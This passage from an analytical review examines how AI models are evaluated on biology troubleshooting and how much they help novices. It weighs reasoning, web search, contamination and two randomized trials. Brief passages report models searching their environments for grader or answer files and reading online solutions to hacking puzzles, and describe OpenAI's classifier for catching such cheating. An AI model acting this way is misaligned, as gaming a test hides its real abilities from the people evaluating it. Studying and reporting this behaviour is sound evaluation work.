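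|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning prompt | 21.8% | 28.9% | 29.4% | 49.5% |
| None | 24.0% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| Step by step | 24.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 52.5% |

The model did slightly better without the reasoning prompt on all four tests. On the VCT the difference is about two questions out of 101, which means little by itself, and Meta describes the effect of the prompts as small. The other three prompts were longer, and either cast the model as a panel of famous experts, set out principles of good science, or told it to brainstorm before answering. With each of these three, the model scored lower on every test than it did with no prompt.

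The comparison shows that a step-by-step prompt adds almost nothing to a model like Code World Model, which Meta had already trained to reason. Such a prompt could still help an ordinary chat model without that training. The results don't show that reasoning is useless, because Code World Model may have reasoned whatever the prompt said. Meta does not report whether its chains of thought were shorter without the step-by-step prompt.

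Chat models that write out their steps before answering can score similarly to reasoning models on some tasks, as would be expected if prompting can give them part of what reasoning models do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared the two kinds on five sets of labelling tasks that call for expert knowledge outside the laboratory. The reasoning models, o3-mini at medium effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, were usually a little more accurate than the best non-reasoning models, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a statistically significant lead, and only on two of the five sets.

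A chat model that beats virologists may therefore have done some reasoning in its answer, even if it is called "non-reasoning". That term describes how the developer trained the model, and doesn't mean that the model answered with only a list of letters.

More thinking time may also help with rare knowledge. SecureBio's World Class Bio is a written test of 96 questions on biology that only a handful of specialists know. Counting only the questions each model answered, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%. OpenAI designs its Pro models to spend more computing power on each answer, so this is close to a comparison of two effort settings. But the Pro score has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the true difference could be much smaller than 7 points.

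Safety reports often lack comparisons like these because developers and outside testers want to know the most a model can do, so they tend to choose the highest setting. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's VCT score at a very high effort but gave no score at a lower one. xAI released Grok 4.1 in thinking and non-thinking forms and tested both for refusals, but it published biology scores only for the thinking form, which got 61% on the text-only VCT. Reporting only the highest setting makes sense for judging risk, but it doesn't show how much thinking contributed to the score.

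### How much knowledge alone can explain

According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, about seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. By October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead of about three-quarters of the virologists.

o3 outscored the average virologist by 21.7 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained as a reasoning model, led by 11.5 points, a little more than half of o3's lead. Assuming five independent statements per question, the virologists judged about 74% of statements correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 80% and o3 about 85%, so Claude's lead was again more than half of o3's.

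Reasoning could account for the other 10 points, but so could image reading, newer training data or a difference between the two developers. The on/off results suggest a wide range for reasoning's share. Turning thinking on raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 10 points on ProtocolQA, which would cover the whole remainder, and by 2 points on BioLP-Bench, which would cover less than a quarter of it. VCT questions resemble both tests. As in ProtocolQA, they describe a result and list statements that a model can check one at a time, but many of the statements depend on a small practical fact, as in BioLP-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, scored well below o3 at 37.6%, only 4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

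SecureBio attributes the early lead to knowledge of the field's consensus, which it compares to the wisdom of crowds. If this is right, models should beat individual experts more easily than a panel's combined answer. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test of August 2025 showed this pattern, but that is only mild support, because a consensus score is harder for any test-taker to beat.

The knowledge that helps models troubleshoot must go beyond textbook biology, because some models do well on tests of biology knowledge but troubleshoot poorly. Every model in the 2025 comparison beat the human score on WMDP-Bio, though that score came from only two experts. Even the small Qwen2.5-7B got 73.5%, 13 points more than the experts. Yet it scored 8.9% on BioLP-Bench and 19.4% on ProtocolQA, where 19.4% is no better than guessing among five options. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B got 85.1% on WMDP-Bio but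 only 12.0% on BioLP-Bench.

AI models that fail at troubleshooting may lack the practical details that scientists seldom write down, or they may know the details and fail to apply them. Qwen3-8B's jump on ProtocolQA shows a failure to apply knowledge, because thinking time could not have added facts. The Claude models' results on BioLP-Bench look more like missing knowledge, because thinking did little for the older model and a newer one did far better without thinking.

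Grok 4 and its successor Grok 4.20 are a case where other abilities improved and VCT scores did not. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives these results for the two models:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55% | 54% | 22% |
| ProtocolQA | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| Cloning scenarios | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| Figure reading | 29% | 66% | 77% |

The cloning scenarios are multi-step reasoning problems about joining pieces of DNA. Grok 4.20 gained 22 points on them and 37 on figure reading, which xAI credits to training with images. If weak reasoning or image reading had limited Grok 4's VCT score, Grok 4.20 should have improved there too. A lack of practical knowledge may have been the obstacle instead, or many of the remaining questions may have answers that only their authors would accept. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with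 the experts' answer key.

This case is limited evidence. The cloning set has only 33 questions, so the gain is about seven questions. It is also unclear which VCT questions xAI used. xAI reported a score of 60% for Grok 4 on text-only questions in its earlier card, and 55% in the later one without stating whether the test included images. If it did, a model can more than double its score on scientific figures without improving on the VCT's photographs. But 54% would then be higher than the 52.0% that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.5 in the same month, so xAI may have used a different version of the questions.

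### Inference and tacit judgement

*BenchBench-Protocol* offers a more recent view of what the best models lack. Each task gives a model a published protocol and a scientist's question about adapting or checking it. In 29 of the 149 tasks the main purpose is troubleshooting, and in another 35 it is to interpret a measurement or result. The model writes a free-text answer, and GPT-5.6 Terra grades it against a list of criteria that come from what a scientist actually changed. For each criterion $i$, the answer gets a mark $c_i$ of 0, 1 or 2, and the criterion has a weight $w_i$ for its importance. The score is

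$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

so an answer that fully meets every criterion gets 100%.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 59.2%. The other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%, although all of them ran at their highest reasoning setting and could search the web.

The researchers informally reviewed the failures and found that models did relatively well when they had to work out what the experimental evidence implied. The models did worse when a task required tacit knowledge of what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach. The researchers suggest this may explain the models' weaker results on troubleshooting and adapting procedures.

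In the tomato experiment, it takes only logic and basic knowledge to infer from the band in the control that stray DNA is present. Reasoning can also list the possible sources, such as the water, the primers and the bench. Past experience with contamination helps in deciding which to replace or clean first, because it teaches which is usually the source.

The researchers ran each task ten times. When they counted only the best of the ten answers, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 59% to about 75%. The model could sometimes produce a better answer than it usually gave, which suggests that it lost some marks by failing to use what it knew. It missed the remaining quarter of the marks in all ten attempts, and missing knowledge is a more plausible reason for those losses. Picking the best of ten also favors answers that were graded generously by chance, so failures to use knowledge probably explain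 somewhat fewer of the lost marks than the rise in score suggests.

No human experts took the test, so we can't tell whether models are worse than experts at tacit judgement. At least two reviewers with PhDs approved each task, but the criteria come from one scientist's changes to one protocol. Another good scientist might have ranked the possible causes differently and lost marks. The researchers also selected difficult tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models handle everyday adjustments.

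The test has no low-effort condition either, so its scores cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of knowledge. Running the same nine models with thinking turned down would help. If reasoning lets them draw conclusions from evidence, their scores on tasks that require this should fall sharply, as they did on ProtocolQA. Scores on tasks that need an expert's sense of what usually goes wrong should change much less.

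## Tests with and without web search

A model that never learned a practical detail in training may still find it online while it answers. If newer models troubleshoot better mainly because they can search the web, their scores should drop when testers switch browsing off. OpenAI switched it off for two troubleshooting tests in early 2025, and the scores changed by one or two points. Search made a far bigger difference on questions about the contents of a particular paper and on hacking puzzles whose solutions were online.

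### What a model could find online

In the tomato example, a tube with no leaf DNA gives a band that should not be there. A model with a search tool could look for several things that might help:

- a published protocol for the same experiment, to compare the steps
- the troubleshooting guide from the maker of the PCR kit, which may well have an entry on bands in the water control
- a forum thread by someone who had the same problem and traced it to a bottle of water
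- the test question itself, with its answer

A scientist with a failed experiment would try the first three, so a model that uses them is doing the task. If the model instead finds the test's own answer, it gets credit without troubleshooting, which is a form of contamination.

ProtocolQA and its successor in LABBench2, ProtocolQA2, contain questions about errors that the question writers planted in protocols. Many of the original protocols are public, so a model that finds the original can use it as an answer key, comparing the two texts to find the altered step without using any knowledge of why the step matters.

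Web search can also make troubleshooting worse. For example, a forum post describing faint smudges on a gel as mostly harmless could lead a model to dismiss a band that indicates contamination.

Filtering out searchable questions suits the VCT as a test of how much practical help a model offers, because a model adds little if a beginner could have found the same answer alone. But the filter also removed the problems for which search works best, so the VCT is a poor guide to how useful search is for everyday laboratory problems, many of which a manual can solve.

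### Beating the experts without search

In Reflection AI's tests, open-weight models without any tools beat virologists on written questions. The virologists who took the full test in 2025 could use the internet, so internet access was not enough to bring people up to the models' level.

Neither result measures how much browsing adds to a given model. Beam scored 52% without tools, and its score with a search engine could be about the same or much higher. The virologists had internet access, but no comparable group worked offline, so their average doesn't show how much the internet helped them. Even with such a group, the benefit to people would be weak evidence of the benefit to models, which can read far more pages.

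Models may do well at troubleshooting without search because the questions depend less on isolated facts than on practical knowledge that many sources repeat. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, with browsing off, and the model got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong. Yet in Meta's tests, also without tools, the same model scored nearly twice as high as experts on written VCT questions. The comparison is loose because SimpleQA is not about biology.

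### The same model with browsing on and off

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a system that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI trained further for browsing. OpenAI tested this model with and without web access. It also tested gpt-oss-120b with and without tools on two general exams, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer by searching the web, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many subjects.

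| Model and test | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, ProtocolQA open-ended | 27% | 28% | 1 point |
| Deep research, BioLP-Bench | – | – | 2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 80.9% | 0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9% | 19.0% | 4.1 points |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to use a browser and run Python code, so some of the gains in the last two rows may come from calculation.

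The difference on ProtocolQA is one question out of 108, but a test this small could miss a moderate benefit from browsing. If browsing changed the result on 20 questions, some for the better and some for the worse, chance alone could produce a difference of about 8 percentage points in either direction. BioLP-Bench has 800 questions, but they come from only 11 protocols. A model that misunderstands one protocol may fail dozens of questions at once, so the test is less precise than its size suggests.

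Deep research's ProtocolQA result counts against the idea that search was the main source of progress. The model was built to find things online, but even with web access it answered only 28% of the questions correctly, well short of the median expert's 42%. For the questions it missed, it either could not find what it needed online or did not search for it.

On SecureBio's 350 virology questions, deep research scored 55% with browsing, and a research version with different final training scored 62%. OpenAI says browsing improved performance on this set because the model found useful information, not because it found the answers, which had never been online. It also reports that the research version scored 21% higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so that lead does not measure the effect of browsing.

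These scores cannot be compared with o3's 43.8% on the VCT because OpenAI ran the 350 questions with a single correct option each. The easier format is probably also why the human average on this set was as high as 40%.

Surprisingly, browsing helps with virology questions, which SecureBio wrote to be hard to answer by searching, but hardly at all with ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols. The model may have already learned the well-known protocols in training, so looking them up added little. Many virology questions depend on more obscure facts, which a model may be able to find even though the non-experts who screened the questions could not.

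Later evidence on protocols is more favourable to search. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) finds that tools raised ProtocolQA2 scores in every model family tested. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.0%.

Newer models may search better than deep research did. But the tools in LABBench2 are mainly web search and code execution, and code may have helped models read the protocols in ProtocolQA2, which are longer and sometimes come as PDF files. Models may also have found the original protocols and compared the texts. This could be checked because Laurent and colleagues let their question writers submit their own protocols, including unpublished ones. If tools didn't help with the unpublished protocols, comparison with the originals would be the likely reason they helped with the others.

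### When the answer is in one paper

LitQA2, part of the original LAB-Bench, tests models on multiple-choice questions that do require a search. Each question asks about a finding that a model can normally get only from one particular paper. Meta ran 199 of these questions on its four open-weight models, first with only the question and then with a retrieval tool called PaperQA2, which Meta had loaded with every paper that the questions refer to. The model could query the tool up to five times, and then saw the question and options again before giving its final answer.

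Meta reports that the search tool "dramatically lifts performance". LitQA2 was also the only LAB-Bench test in Meta's report on which at least one model matched or beat the human experts.

This setup makes retrieval unusually easy, because the right paper is always in a small library. On the open web, a model first has to find the paper among millions. Laurent and colleagues tested this harder task with LitQA3, which has 168 questions and no answer options, and with similar questions about patents and clinical trials. Web search and code tools still helped models substantially.

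The models in BioMedArena, however, already did well on such questions without that study's research tools, so retrieval could improve their performance much less. It is unclear why the results differ so much.

Tools helped less when the answer was in a paper's supplementary files, which can be spreadsheets, PDFs or images. Authors often put their detailed methods there, so the temperature or reagent brand that would explain a failed experiment may be online but in a file that models handle badly. Questions that require a specialised scientific database were among the hardest in LABBench2, even with tools.

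### When search should help

A simple model explains why search can transform one test and barely affect another. Suppose that a question depends on one piece of information. Let $k$ be the probability that the model already knows it, $f$ the probability that a search finds it if the model does not, and $u$ the probability that the model uses it correctly. The model scores $ku$ without search, and search adds

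$$(1 - k) \times f \times u$$

Web search produces a large gain only if the model lacks the information, can find it and can use it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Knows it ($k$) | Finds it ($f$) | Uses it ($u$) | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding in one paper | 20% | 90% | 90% | 18% | 83% |
| Failed experiment | 70% | 20% | 60% | 42% | 46% |

In the second row, the model loses most of its marks by misusing information it already has, and search cannot fix that. The formula leaves out lucky guesses and misleading web pages, so it is only a rough guide.

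Exact-match scoring reduces the benefit further, because a search may settle one statement and leave the others in doubt. For a model at o3's level, with five statements per question, settling one statement in every question with certainty would raise the score from 44% to 52%. Settling one statement in only a fifth of the questions would raise it by less than 2 points.

The likely benefit of search for different kinds of troubleshooting question follows from this.

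| What the question depends on | Example | Likely gain from search |
|---|---|---|
| A standard value | The temperature of the copying step in PCR | Small, unless the model doesn't know it |
| A change to a published protocol | An altered incubation time | Possibly large, by comparing the texts |
| An obscure published detail | How one cell type reacts to one reagent | Moderate, if the model can find the paper |
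| A choice between plausible causes | Which ingredient to replace first in the tomato experiment | Small |
| Unwritten know-how | A trick that one laboratory uses | None |

OpenAI designed its tacit-knowledge test around the last row. Some questions require a person to track down a paper's authors or to know people in the field, and others have answers known only to people who have tried the protocol. If that description is accurate, browsing should barely raise scores. A large gain from browsing would mean the knowledge had been written down.

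### OpenAI's controls on browsing

A tester who allows browsing has to stop the model from looking up the test answers. For its August 2025 virology and ProtocolQA tests, OpenAI removed a list of blocked websites from the model's search results. It then used a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, to check the model's browsing for signs of cheating. OpenAI staff reviewed every run it flagged.

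A blocklist can cover only the sites that OpenAI knows about, so a model may still find an answer in a copy or a discussion elsewhere. Staff reviewed only flagged runs, so they would not have seen any cheating that the classifier missed. Blocking too much is also a risk, since a site that hosts test answers may also host useful protocols.

Models sometimes look for a test's answers when they can. Reflection AI found that Beam, during a computer-based DNA design task, searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. Another model, Inkling 1T, searched for hidden instructions. Neither found anything useful, and GLM-5.2 got a perfect score without looking. Searching for an answer key therefore doesn't prove that a score is inflated, so reviewers have to check what the model found.

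The controls also differed between tests at first. On the advice of external reviewers, OpenAI reran o3 on ProtocolQA with a blocklist to make its result consistent with the others.

A comparison between models is unfair if only some of them can browse, even if answers are blocked. In its August 2025 comparison on long-form biology questions, OpenAI gave browsing to o3, o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, but not to Kimi K2, Qwen 3 or DeepSeek R1. Any lead for OpenAI's models could therefore be due to web access. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not go well beyond what existing open-weight models could do. The unequal access probably favoured gpt-oss-120b, so in this respect it makes the conclusion safer.

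Giving every model a browser would not completely solve the problem, because models differ in how well they use any given browser. SecureBio let DeepSeek R1 browse in a separate assessment, and OpenAI says the browsing software added some uncertainty to the result.

### Contamination

Switching browsing off stops a model from looking up test answers, but not from recalling answers that were in its training data. OpenAI considers BioLP-Bench contaminated because its questions are public, and sees some risk of contamination for ProtocolQA too. It argues that the small differences between scores with and without browsing suggest that contamination had little effect.

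This is good evidence that the model was not looking up answers, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorised them from its training data, because a model that had would do equally well with and without web search. The low score on ProtocolQA is better evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised many of the answers should have scored above 28%.

Browsing can badly distort a score, as it did on hacking puzzles, where the model has to break into a deliberately weak computer system and find a hidden piece of text. With up to 12 attempts at each university-level puzzle, deep research solved 55% without browsing and 91% with it. OpenAI then examined the runs and found many in which the model had read a published solution or a crucial hint. The table gives success rates for single attempts with browsing.

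| Puzzle level | All runs | Runs without online hints or solutions |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After OpenAI removed the contaminated runs, the scores with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error. Nearly all the apparent benefit of browsing had come from finding solutions online. The correction may go slightly too far, because the model might have solved some of those puzzles anyway. But without the correction, readers would have concluded that web access made the model much better at hacking.

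One way to stop models from finding a troubleshooting test's answers online is to keep the questions private, as SecureBio and OpenAI did with the 350 virology questions. The model can still search for useful information, so a private test is the right kind for measuring how much search helps. However, outsiders cannot check the answer key.

Unpublished protocols offer further protection because the model cannot find the original text and compare it with the test version. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench after its external reviewers recommended an uncontaminated alternative to ProtocolQA. Some of the protocols in TroubleshootingBench are altered versions of published ones, so a model could still find the unaltered parts.

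Test makers can also replace or revise their questions. If the answers to the 2025 VCT had leaked, models should do worse on new questions than on old ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the original test and a revised version were almost identical, which is mildly reassuring. Separate scores for the questions SecureBio kept and those it added would be more convincing, because leaked answers would still help with any question in both versions. Leaked answers can also help with reworded questions. Laurent and colleagues made some of LitQA3's questions by removing the answer options from LitQA2's, and a model that had memorised the old answers could still use them.

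## Trials in which novices used the models

A model's test score doesn't show whether a beginner with a failed experiment can get useful help from the model. Two studies gave novices access to leading models of mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with novices who had only the internet. In the study done at a computer, novices with models did far better. In the laboratory study, they did somewhat better at most individual tasks but no better at completing the core set of tasks.

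Neither study compared models with and without image input, reasoning or browsing, so neither can isolate their separate effects. But both show where novices got stuck, and whether a model that was better at reading images could have helped.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. After a four-hour course on using AI models, 77 were randomly assigned to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

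Participants worked for four hours a day, five days a week. They had goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could not ask anyone for technical help. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for each of five tasks. The "core" set was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

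| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core set. The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the models would occur by chance about three times in four.

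The benefit was clearest in cell culture, but its P value of 0.059 was slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test was only for a benefit from models, and a test for either benefit or harm would have given a P value about twice as high. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% with models against 62.5% without) and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

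Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have helped a fair amount or done slight harm, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

The group with models also got further through the tasks, and more of its members completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist in the later steps.

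### Photographs and videos

About 60% of the participants who had access to models uploaded images to them. The number of images a participant uploaded did not predict whether they succeeded at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. The odds ratio here compares people whose upload counts differ by one standard deviation. For someone with a 69% chance of success, the interval corresponds to a chance between 57% and 77%, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit, a moderate harm or no effect.

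Even a precise estimate would not have measured the value of image input, because participants chose when to upload images. A participant has more reason to photograph a cloudy cell culture than a thriving one. If the model's advice saves the cloudy culture, that participant succeeds just like one who had no problem and uploaded nothing, so uploading appears to make no difference. Uploading could also appear more helpful than it was if careful participants uploaded more images but would have succeeded anyway.

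The count of uploaded images leaves out those sent to Claude, which produced about a quarter of the models' text, so some of the 40% of participants who seemed never to upload an image may have done so. The count also seems to include images from every task, though it was compared only with success at cell culture. A proper test of image input would give all participants the same models and randomly block uploads for half of them.

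Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants could choose between several models, so votes for AI may have been split, and people in the AI group used models more often than any single website. But YouTube may also have ranked first because, as Hong and colleagues suggest, people learn skills such as keeping cells sterile, or judging by eye whether they are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text.

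Image input lets a model interpret photographs of a novice's cells, but even a model that read every photograph correctly could be a poor substitute for a video showing how an expert does the work by hand. Both groups had YouTube, so the trial measured only what models added to it. Models might have added more for people without videos.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding and long-form tasks, each under only one of the two conditions.

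On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. If each question had five independent statements, the novices' accuracy per statement would be about 55% without models, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 77% with them, slightly above the experts' 74%.

Their score was low partly because the VCT's web-search filter had removed the questions that novices with only the internet were most likely to get right. The comparison shows that models can help with questions that a search engine can't answer, but it overstates how much they help with ordinary laboratory questions.

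Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

The exception was a long-form virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone received the key scientific paper for this task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models with little to add. If so, the models may have helped on other tasks partly by finding the right information.

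There are other possible reasons. The models did not automatically receive the paper, they refused some requests, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for participants. Running the task again without supplying the paper would help show which explanation is right.

### Novices with models against models alone

On most of the tests, a model working alone did better than a novice using models. On the VCT, o3 had scored 43.8% by itself, 16 points more than the assisted novices. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap on SecureBio's molecular biology test, where novices with models scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, novices with models scored 42.2% and models alone scored 60.5%.

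The novices scored 41.3% on the human pathogens test, about the same as the 41.1% average for models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add value on more open-ended questions. But the result is doubtful because a few participants had found questions from that exam online and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

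Assisted novices probably lost marks because they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When they said they were completely sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense when the user has far less expertise than the model.

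Deference is a worse strategy when the model is wrong, as it often was during the DNA assembly task in Active Site's trial.

### Why the benefit was smaller at the bench

Odds ratios make the written and laboratory results easier to compare. The UK AI Security Institute, which also ran a study of protocol writing, reports that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. The other odds ratios in the table are calculated from the success rates.

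| What novices did | With models | Internet only | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a VCT question correctly | 27.7% | 5.1% | 7.1 |
| Wrote a feasible protocol | – | – | 4.7 |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.8 |
| Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The computer study and the laboratory trial used models from about the same time, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

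Active Site had planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. So few participants did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

The core measure has the same weakness as exact-match scoring, because a participant who succeeds at two of the three tasks gets no credit. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies. Novices scored more than five times as high on the VCT with models, while even a threefold benefit in the laboratory is unlikely according to the pooled estimate.

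The trial's results were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They had expected models to help most with DNA assembly, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and to make little difference to cell culture. Much of the DNA task is planning at a computer, where models should have had an advantage, but they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials.

The original analysis understated how often this planning failed. It counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the lab work with a workable plan. The 12 successes were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

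The 41% may be too high an estimate for the others, since people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, 31 of the 60 participants who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. Better image reading would not have fixed this, because choosing the DNA pieces depends on analysing their sequences. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in its 2025 tests, in which models could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to produce a complete design.

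A VCT question supplies the relevant facts, but a novice at the bench has to decide what to tell the model and may leave out something important. In the tomato example, a beginner might photograph the six leaf samples without the control tube and ask whether the leaves contain the sequence. A model could read that photograph correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the evidence of contamination is in the control tube.

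Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models did. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from models than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of models on cell culture, but their trial was a poor test of this idea because nearly all the participants had very little experience.

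Of the 29 people with a workable plan for DNA assembly, 17 still failed. Some probably made manual mistakes that no written advice would have prevented. It's unclear how many, because a model could also have given them bad instructions for the later steps.

The cell culture results suggest that people can learn at least some bench skills without a teacher. More than half of the novices without models succeeded, although the task depends on sterile technique and on recognising healthy cells, which scientists usually learn from a colleague. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard. The cell culture results support their argument for basic skills. The low success rates on the other tasks are harder to interpret, because planning errors and manual errors both contributed.

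### Whether using the model more helps

The UK AI Security Institute reports more encouraging results from its own laboratory studies. It says novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It published no figures for this finding in its December 2025 report, but said it aimed to release more of the results.

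This is another correlation among people who chose how much to use a model. People whose experiments are going well may keep working for longer and so have more to ask about. Persistent people may also both ask more questions and succeed more often, so the correlation could reflect their persistence rather than help from the model.

Hong and colleagues looked for the same relationship in cell culture. People who exchanged more text with the models had somewhat higher odds of success (odds ratio 1.39 per standard deviation, interval 0.71 to 2.73). This result is consistent with both the Institute's finding and no relationship.

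Other laboratory evidence is scarce. In a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory with no bench experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, using either a reasoning model or only the internet. Hong and colleagues say earlier hands-on studies like this one can't settle whether models help, because they had ten or fewer participants or were short.

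### What newer models might change

The models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so there is good reason to expect a larger benefit today. But better advice helps only if novices ask for it, follow it and carry it out correctly, and measuring whether they do would take another trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

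Forecasters overestimated how well novices with models would do in the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, to predict the results. The median prediction was that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

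After learning the results, the forecasters expected a success rate with models of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. The forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many participants had failed because of a bad plan, and models seem to have improved at planning.

Active Site intends to repeat the trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the trial's researchers, recommends running such studies every six months. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether these studies overestimate or underestimate the effect models have outside a trial.

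A repeat of the 2025 trial with the same number of people could easily miss a real benefit again. If 6.6% of people succeed without models and 13% with them, a trial would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Easier tasks or credit for partial progress would reduce that number.
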